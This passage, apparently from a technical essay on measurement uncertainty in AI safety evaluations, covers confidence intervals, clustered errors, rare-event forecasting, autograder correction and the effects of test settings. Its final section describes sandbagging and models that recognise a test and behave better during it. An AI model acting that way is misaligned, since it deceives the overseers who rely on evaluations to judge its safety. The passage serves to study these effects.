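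The problem is worse than this average suggests when failure rates are low. If the true rate is 3.5% and the test has 100 independent responses, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, as calculated from the binomial distribution. Nearly all the misses occur when the test shows zero or one failure, which puts the whole interval below the true rate. At a safety gate, underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

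Three alternatives avoid most of the problem. The *Clopper–Pearson* (exact) interval excludes a candidate rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. The *Wilson* interval still uses a normal curve but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the measured rate. A simple *Bayesian* interval comes from assuming at first that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then updating on the results.

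| Method | 95% interval for 14 failures in 400 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 1.9% to 5.8% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at the start | 2.1% to 5.8% |

The upper limit of the normal interval is about half a point lower than the others. All four intervals include the 5% gate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks for the exact interval in reports of safety tests. The choice makes little difference here, and some extra width is acceptable at a safety gate. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal formula works well enough on large tests, but they still prefer the alternatives because these take only a line or two of code, do no worse on large tests, and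 spare the tester from deciding how large is large enough.

### Requests that share a topic

All these intervals treat the 400 responses as independent, although the 10 requests in each of the 40 topics tend to get similar responses. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error* for such tests:

u² = (1/n²) × Σ over topics of ( Σ over the topic's responses of (s − s̄) )²

Here s is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the overall rate of harmful responses. The formula adds up the deviations from s̄ within each topic, then squares each sum. If the failures in a topic occur together, their deviations add up and the standard error increases. If failures are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

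Accounting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Applied to the invented test, the formula gives very different results depending on where the 14 failures occurred.

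| Where the 14 failures occurred | Clustered standard error | Ratio of variances, clustered to ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 14 topics with one each | 0.75 points | 0.7 |
| 8 topics with 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.25 points | 1.9 |
| 2 topics with seven each | 2.41 points | 6.9 |

The first row is below 0.92 points because no two of its failures fell in the same topic, whereas independent failures sometimes would by chance.

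The ratio in the last column is the *design effect*, a quantity from survey statistics. For groups of equal size m, its expected value is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. Suppose the hypothetical developer estimates ρ at 0.1 from tests of an earlier model on the same topics. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the standard error rises from 0.92 to 0.92 × √1.9 ≈ 1.27 percentage points. The 400 requests carry as much information as about 210 independent ones. The developer uses 1.27 points as the standard uncertainty from sampling.

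Kaur advises against putting the 210 into the exact interval, because that interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside an interval from a model of the dependence, such as a *beta-binomial* model, in which each topic has its own failure rate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model of this kind was the only method with the right coverage on small clustered tests. As a rough guide for the invented test, a Wilson interval with its variance multiplied by 1.9 runs from 1.7% to 6.9%.

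### How well the design effect predicts real results

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real evaluation data. The data came from GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns school mathematics problems into templates and produces variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small model on each draw. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when each draw had 100 templates with one variant each, and 9.2 points when it had 10 templates with 10 variants each.

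The correlation within a template was about 0.74. Intervals that assumed independence stayed nearly the same width throughout, but the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The formula above predicted the right direction, but its predicted ratio of standard deviations was 13% to 21% too small because the comparison case used so many of the available templates that its scores varied unusually little. After Qiu accounted for the limited supply of templates, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52.

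On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project (ρ) was about 0.04. The two values of ρ would give the invented test standard errors of 2.54 and 1.07 points, so a tester cannot safely assume a value without data.

A test with very few groups cannot supply the data needed to estimate ρ. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two projects and built intervals by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With only one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was nothing to resample. Widening the ordinary interval with a correlation taken from ten other systems' results raised the figure to about 94% or 95%. This is less of a problem for the invented test, which has 40 topics, but a developer who tested only four topics would need to take ρ from earlier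 tests.

This correction worked less well when Qiu scored each mathematics problem by whether at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. With 10 templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. The intervals would therefore need a separate check before being used with a pass/fail threshold on the ten-attempt rate.

The standard error also depends on whether the topics are a fixed list or a sample from a larger set. If the 40 topics were everything the gate covered, and the test always included 10 requests from each, differences between topics would add no sampling error. If two topics accounted for all 14 failures, the standard error would then be about 0.51 percentage points instead of 2.41. Qiu found the same effect on MATH-500, a mathematics test. Treating its combinations of subject and difficulty as random groups made the design effect appear to fit well,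 but keeping the mix of combinations fixed removed the extra variation. The hypothetical developer uses the larger standard error because the public will ask about disallowed topics beyond the 40.

### Several responses to each request

Repeating each request reduces W/K but leaves B unchanged, so the benefit depends on how failures are distributed across requests. The next table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for 400 requests under the four patterns from the earlier comparison of one attempt with ten. It does not account for topics.

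| Pattern of failures | One response each | Ten responses each | Ten each, wrongly counted as 4,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 3.5% of the time | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 35% of requests fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 7% of requests fail half the time, the rest never | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 3.5% of requests always fail, the rest never | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

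If the same requests fail every time, nine extra responses to each add no information. To calculate the standard error correctly, the tester first averages the responses to each request, then treats the 400 averages as the data or groups them by topic as before.

In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sampling two responses per question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Safety tests also show diminishing returns. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict over 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and three responses raised this to 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that the gains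 flatten after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to the pattern of repeated results, and the model's estimates from 5 trials per task closely matched a reference based on 80.

Lowering the temperature also makes responses more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance. In an example with true/false questions, a temperature of zero turns every success probability into 0 or 1, which eliminates W but triples B. In the invented test, lowering the temperature would also change the measurand, which the developer defined for production settings.

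### Mixed models

AI 800-3 recommends a further method, the *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates the variation between and within questions together. A simple version for one AI model is

ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) = β + bᵢ, with bᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

where pᵢ is the probability of failure on question i, β is the general level and bᵢ is the question's own offset. The logarithm keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If repeated responses to one question resemble each other more than responses to different questions do, the fitted σ² is large. The fitted model then gives B as the variance of pᵢ across questions and W as the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

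Keller and colleagues tried this approach in simulations and on results from 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. When the statistical model suited the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals.

Separating variation between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question can also reveal differences that an average hides. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. In a safety test, the equivalent difference would distinguish a model that fails reliably on a few topics from one that occasionally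 fails on any topic. The first needs repairs on those topics, while the second is more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps asking.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that the questions are random draws, that their offsets follow a bell curve, and that repeated responses to a question are independent once its offset is known. NIST notes that the method provides some ways to check its assumptions. The bell curve assumption is especially doubtful in safety tests, where a model may refuse most requests every time and comply with a few nearly every time. Because the invented test has only one yes/no response per request, we could use it to estimate offsets for topics but not for individual requests.

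Other researchers already use mixed models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt an offset when analysing repeated runs of safety benchmarks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives each scientific paper an offset when comparing human and AI reviews. In that study, one difference in correctness was borderline in a simple paired analysis (p = 0.046) and very clear in the mixed model (p < 0.001). The paper attributes such changes to the mixed model's greater statistical power, but when a result depends this much on the method, a report should give both analyses.

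### Comparing two models on the same questions

A developer may also want to know whether a new version is safer than the last. If both versions respond to the same requests, the tester should calculate the difference for each request and then the standard error of those differences. Miller shows that this is equivalent to

u(A − B)² = u(A)² + u(B)² − 2 × r × u(A) × u(B)

where A and B are now the two versions' scores and r is the correlation between their results on the same requests. Requests that are difficult for one version are usually difficult for the other, so r is positive and the difference is more precise than two separate scores would suggest. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. (Miller's worked example gives a third, which does not follow from the formula. The same slip affects the example's estimate that detecting a difference of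 three points takes about 970 questions. The corrected figure is about 730.)

Suppose an earlier version gave harmful help with 26 of the same 400 requests, and 10 of these were among the new version's 14. Ignoring topics, the improvement is 3.0 points. If the tester treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error is 1.54 points and the 95% interval just includes zero. Pairing the results by request reduces the standard error to 1.11 points and gives an interval from 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the evidence for an improvement is fairly strong. This result does not show that the new version meets the 5% gate, because a fixed limit has no sampling error for pairing to cancel.

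### When the test finds no failures

For the gravest harms, a developer hopes to see no failures at all. The ordinary standard error is then zero, which would wrongly imply certainty. The exact method still works. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent responses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1%. Kaur gives the numbers needed for lower rates.

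| Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Independent trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents in simulated environments, where 45 episodes without a failure show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

Kaur argues that a test with no failures can be strong evidence when the harm would otherwise be common. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to give useful evidence about a failure rate of 1%. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would complete it without a failure 59% of the time. For rates of 0.01% or below, none of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined is nearly large enough.

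Clustering weakens these bounds too. In the extreme case where the ten requests in each topic always succeed or fail together, 300 requests amount to 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Similarly, according to Kaur, an expert attacker who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last response, has completed one trial. A second independent trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

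### Forecasting rare behaviours

A model in wide use may receive billions of requests, far more than any developer can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risks at that scale from a small test in which no failure occurs. The method records how close each request comes to causing a failure.

The first step is to estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A request that the model nearly always refuses may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The second step is to convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The third step is to take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points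 often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives the expected score of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request. Suppose p is 0.001% for the riskiest request in a hundred and 0.01% for the riskiest in a thousand. The factor is then 0.8, and the forecast for p is about 0.06% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, 0.3% for 100,000 and 0.9% for a million.

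Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For four Claude models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but some of the others were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

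Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Calculating it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any responses, but it misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more responses per request and looked for a keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

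Evaluators can also use the forecast to estimate the chance of at least one harmful response. For n requests with one response each, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that the response to request i is harmful. It can be high even if no single request is very risky. For example, if each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

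The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. Attackers who adapt to the model violate the first assumption. The published checks covered sets at most about a thousand times larger than the test set, and the forecasts had no uncertainty intervals.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the assumptions can fail on real data. They used toxic prompts from real users to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. According to their analysis, this can happen if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, or if deployment includes a dangerous kind of request that is too rare to appear in the test. No extrapolation method can detect the second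 problem from the test scores alone if common requests reveal little about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecast more accurate, and have tried this on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

A high forecast is a good reason to strengthen safeguards, but a low one is weak evidence that the model is safe. A low forecast cannot replace the upper bound from a test with no failures, because that bound requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

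Other methods make rare failures frequent enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an unsafe version of the model and reweights the results to estimate how often the original would produce them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and draw more samples from partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. These methods produce actual failures, so their estimates do not depend on extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, especially with agents that can act outside the test.

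### Signs of a faulty calculation

A published interval that extends below zero or has no width shows that the tester used the normal approximation where it fails. For 400 responses, the lower end of the normal interval is below zero with one, two or three failures. The problem is worse for single topics. One failure in ten responses gives a normal interval from −9% to 29%, while the exact interval runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. Cutting off the negative part makes the interval look sensible but leaves the upper end too low.

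Counting repeated responses as new questions is harder to spot. The warning sign is a very small standard error combined with a sample size larger than the number of distinct requests. In the earlier table, this mistake gives a standard error of 0.29 points for every pattern of failures, even when the correct figure is 0.92.

A report can also mix up the count of prompts and the count of responses. Kaur examined Anthropic's published results for Claude 2. Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

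If a developer stops collecting responses once the result looks good, a model that should fail is more likely to pass, and neither the score nor its interval shows that the developer stopped early. Suppose a model has a true rate of 6% and the threshold is 5%, so the model should fail. If the developer always collects 400 independent responses, the model passes 23% of the time. If the developer checks after 100 responses, stops if the rate is at most 5%, and otherwise continues to 400, the model passes 51% of the time. More frequent checks would raise this further. A reader can detect early stopping only by comparing the number of responses with a plan the developer wrote before the test.

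A developer who has fixed the final sample size can safely stop early when a model is clearly failing, since this cannot create a false pass. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* suggests stopping once the estimates have settled to a chosen precision. This is safer than stopping as soon as the model passes, but it can still bias estimates of rare failures. The estimated standard error is smaller when the measured rate is low, so a run that happens to begin with few failures seems precise too early. Setting a minimum number of responses in advance limits this bias.

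## Errors from graders, test settings and elicitation

The standard error of 1.27 percentage points in the invented test covers only sampling error. It leaves out grading mistakes by the autograder, effects of the test set-up on the score, and any underperformance by the model. Police calibrate a radar against known speeds, correct its readings and include the uncertainty of the correction in the result. Evaluators can do the same for the whole testing pipeline, starting with the grader.

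### Correcting for the autograder's mistakes

An autograder's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unmarked. To estimate both, the developer compares the autograder's marks with human labels for the same responses. In the invented test, the autograder caught 85 of 100 harmful responses and wrongly marked 5 of 500 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.99.

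If p is the true rate and q the observed rate, then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the harmful responses that the autograder catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to autograders. In the invented test, the corrected rate is 0.025 / 0.84, or 2.98%, which is about 12 harmful responses in 400. The autograder would catch about 10 of these and wrongly mark about 4 harmless responses, giving the 14 it marked.

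The correction can raise or lower the rate. For this autograder, misses and false alarms cancel out when the true rate is 6.25%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. A model with a true rate of exactly 5%, the pass threshold, would have a raw rate of 5.2%.

The corrected rate has its own uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues calculate as

u² = [ u(q)² + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

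where Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, m₁ the number of labelled harmful responses (100) and m₀ the number of labelled harmless ones (500). The first term is the sampling uncertainty, which grows from 1.27 to 1.27 / 0.84 ≈ 1.51 points. The other two terms are the uncertainty of the correction itself, and together they come to 0.53 points.

Nearly all of the 0.53 points comes from the specificity. About 97% of the responses are harmless, so even a small error in the false-alarm rate noticeably affects the result. Labelling 500 more harmless responses would reduce this to 0.38 points, while labelling 500 more harmful ones would reduce it only to 0.52. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. They also add one correct and one incorrect mark to each group before calculating an interval. Otherwise an autograder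 with no false alarms in 500 responses would seem to have a specificity of 1, with no uncertainty.

Simulation can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a model to decide which of 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers were similar, and calibrated it on 164 pairs. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the scientific papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate. The spread of the results includes uncertainty from both the sampling and the correction.

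For a single test of 400 responses, people could read every response with less effort than the 600 calibration labels took. They could also read just the 14 marked responses, which would remove the false alarms and leave only the misses to estimate. Calibration is worth the effort when the developer uses the same autograder for larger tests and later models, provided the autograder's error rates stay the same.

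### When the correction fails

Statisticians call the denominator of the correction *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The formula works only if J is above zero, meaning that the grader flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition. Dividing by a small J magnifies every other error. The invented autograder's J of 0.84 increases the sampling uncertainty by about a fifth, but a J of 0.2 would multiply it by five.

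*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a severe example of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and an autograder marked each answer right or wrong. In biology, the autograder's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The table gives several estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points.

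| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | – |
| Raw autograder marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates gave the wrong sign with high apparent confidence, and was further from the truth than the raw marks. PPI++, a form of *prediction-powered inference*, instead uses human labels on some of the tested model's own responses and adjusts the result from those labels using the autograder's marks on the other responses. It gives those marks little weight if the autograder is poor. In biology it found the right sign but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value.

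In mathematics, the same autograder was more accurate, and the data were consistent with equal values of J for the two models. The models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays valid when the share of harmful responses differs between the calibration set and the test, which can bias PPI methods. They assume that the autograder's two error rates are the same in both sets. Fiedler's results show that these rates can depend heavily on which model's responses are being graded. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that two systems may seem to differ in safety when only the autograder's accuracy on them differs. Fiedler recommends calibrating on each model separately. This takes a lot of labelling when failures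 are rare, because a random sample of 100 responses from the invented test would contain only about three harmful ones. Most of the 100 harmful responses used for calibration must therefore come from other tests, and the developer should check that they resemble the new model's harmful responses.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of eight open models by the industry consortium MLCommons, the autograder's error rates on human-labelled responses clearly did not carry over to the benchmark. The autograder missed 16.4% of the harmful labelled responses and marked 37.9% of the harmless ones as harmful. At those rates, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 37.9% of the time, but the benchmark's overall failure rates were only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. Correcting for the labelled-set error rates gives −59% and −42%, which are impossible,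 so the autograder must have behaved differently on the benchmark's responses. One possible reason is that the labelled responses came from only 15 original prompts.

MLCommons advises against treating its absolute rates as precise, and grades each model relative to a reference system so that some of the grader's error cancels. A fixed pass/fail threshold has no reference system, so this error does not cancel. Graders may do worse on the hardest cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four safety autograders were little better than chance on responses that another autograder had already marked as harmful.

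Human labels are also fallible. Nine MLCommons reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was a violation (0.88, where 1 is perfect). They agreed less on whether the response treated the harmful act as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gave practical help (0.63), the two judgements behind that verdict. Only one reviewer labelled each of the other 819 responses, so the consistency of those labels can't be measured.

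Coding benchmarks use test programs as graders, and these make mistakes too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public programming tasks. An automated pipeline judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tests rejected working solutions over details the prompt never specified, which lowered models' scores, while others accepted incomplete solutions, which raised them. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

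### Effects of the test set-up

Scores also change when the model, questions and grader stay the same. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, where many evaluators expect identical answers.

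One reason for this is that computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on details such as how many requests a server processes together. A tiny change in probability can alter one word, which may change the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two 16-bit number formats on four small models. The probability of the model's top word choice fluctuated by about 0.2 to 0.5 points with BF16, the less precise format, and by less than 0.1 points with FP16. A changed word does not necessarily change the score, so these figures cannot go directly into an uncertainty budget.

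Infrastructure can cause larger shifts. An agent may fail a task because its computer ran out of memory or time. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, one standard set-up produced 2.7 times as many timeouts as another. Anthropic used the more robust set-up and published its time and memory limits with the score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. The unknown results on the other 23 tasks alone leave a 4.6-point range of possible scores on the full set.

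Results also depend on the prompt format and the *scaffold*. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks. They solved 11, 10 and 10 tasks with a scaffold built on the models' tool-calling function, and 8, 7 and 6 with one that uses a different prompting format, called ReAct. The first model solved 13 tasks instead of 11 in a second run with the tool-calling scaffold and identical settings, so much of the difference for any one model could be chance. The drop in all three models is stronger evidence that the scaffold affects results.

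Larger tests give different estimates of how much the scaffold affects scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring that found differences of up to 11 to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified from the scaffold alone. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), three scaffolds scored between 4.2 points below and 4.5 points above a fourth on average, and the choice of model had 5.2 times as large an effect as the choice of scaffold. These results are compatible because the average effect over many benchmarks can be small even when the effect on particular ones is large. Even the smaller effect would be enough to move a model across a nearby pass/fail threshold.

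*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks to find out when adding tasks makes rankings more reliable. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised their reliability by at most about 0.1, because the benchmarks used too few scaffolds.

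A ranking is also easier to get right than a pass/fail result. If a scaffold lowers every model's score by five points, the order stays the same, but some models may fall below a fixed threshold. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the scaffold is part of the measurand. If the threshold applies to a finished product, the product's own scaffold is the right one and adds no uncertainty. If it applies to what a model could do for a determined attacker, the relevant score is the one with the best scaffold the attacker could build, and an average over scaffolds would be too low.

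### Separating settings from response randomness

The hypothetical developer has fixed the production settings, but other details of the test, such as server load, numerical precision and the layout of each request, can still vary. To estimate their effect, it runs the 400 requests ten times in each of ten permitted set-ups and corrects every rate for the autograder's errors. The standard deviation is 0.43 points across the averages for the ten set-ups and 0.50 points across repeated runs in the same set-up.

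The 0.43 points are partly chance, since an average of ten runs still contains a tenth of the variance of a single run. The developer subtracts that part:

u(settings) = √( 0.43² − 0.50²/10 ) ≈ 0.40 percentage points

The subtraction matters because the sampling uncertainty of 1.51 points already includes the randomness of the model's responses. If the developer had run each set-up only once, the rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.64 points, and entering that figure in the uncertainty budget would have counted the randomness twice.

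Ten set-ups give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.77 points. With fewer runs, the subtraction may give a negative variance. Researchers then usually enter zero, though this means only that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. For agents, *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs every model in every harness with every random seed. This fuller design separates the effect of the harness from variation between repeated runs and shows whether a harness suits some models better than others.

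### Which model answered?

Sometimes the pipeline does not test the model the evaluator named. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Claude Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, classifiers checked each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology before it reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log. Developers using the API received a refusal unless they had chosen Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

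Evaluators handled this in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, used the fallback and gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model, although Opus 4.8 had answered roughly 8% of the tasks. In the firm's separate test of professional work, the fallback occurred on only 2% of tasks, so the effect depended on the subject.

Vals AI, another testing firm, published scores both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. The second method lowered its overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model's rank fell from 2nd to 94th. The sampling error on that test is about two points at the higher score, so an ordinary error bar would not indicate such a large gap.

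The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the results by which model did the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. This avoids mixing two models, but the tasks Fable 5 completed alone don't represent the whole test, because the safeguards diverted mainly science questions. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

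How to score refusals and fallback answers depends on the gate. A customer wants to know how the product performs, so answers from the fallback model should count. A capability gate concerns the underlying model. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so counting refusals as failures would make a model look weakest in the subjects where its abilities could be dangerous. Anthropic's biological tests of Sonnet 5 included a version without harmlessness safeguards. The invented test is defined with safeguards on, so refusals by a filter count as harmless and answers from a fallback model count as the system's own.

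The system behind a model's name can also change. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with a new cybersecurity classifier. In *Fable 5 is back*, Mercor, the company behind the programming benchmark APEX-SWE, reported a score of 54.8%, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the classifier, which sent more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8. A result from June would therefore not support a decision about the later release.

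### Errors that push the result one way

Errors from sampling, the grader correction and small differences in settings can raise or lower a result, but other errors shift it in a known direction.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation in a capability test | Capability looks too low |
| Attacks milder than those in use | Failure rate looks too low |
| Deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*) | Capability looks too low |
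| Better behaviour when the model recognises a test | Failure rate looks too low |
| Finding the answer instead of working it out | Capability looks too high |

Weak elicitation can greatly lower a model's score. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes an experiment on 169 programming tasks in which improvements to the harness raised the number solved from 43 to 72, without any change to the model. The second result (43%) is far outside the 95% sampling interval of the first (25%, with an interval from about 20% to 33%). On another benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks with a general-purpose harness and 21.5% with one designed for those tasks. A capability gate set between two such scores would give opposite verdicts on the same model. Because nobody knows the best possible harness, even the higher score is only a lower limit on what the model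 can do.

Some models recognise that they are being tested. In an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 5, with about 2,900 simulated investigations, Anthropic found clear signs of this in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. In one transcript, the model's reasoning described the situation as "a simulated environment for an AI agent evaluation". Anthropic could also distinguish fully invented conversations from real ones using measurements of the model's internal activity and the model's own ratings of realism. Scenarios based on real sessions were harder to distinguish from real conversations, which is a reason to build tests from real use. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate is probably higher than 6%.

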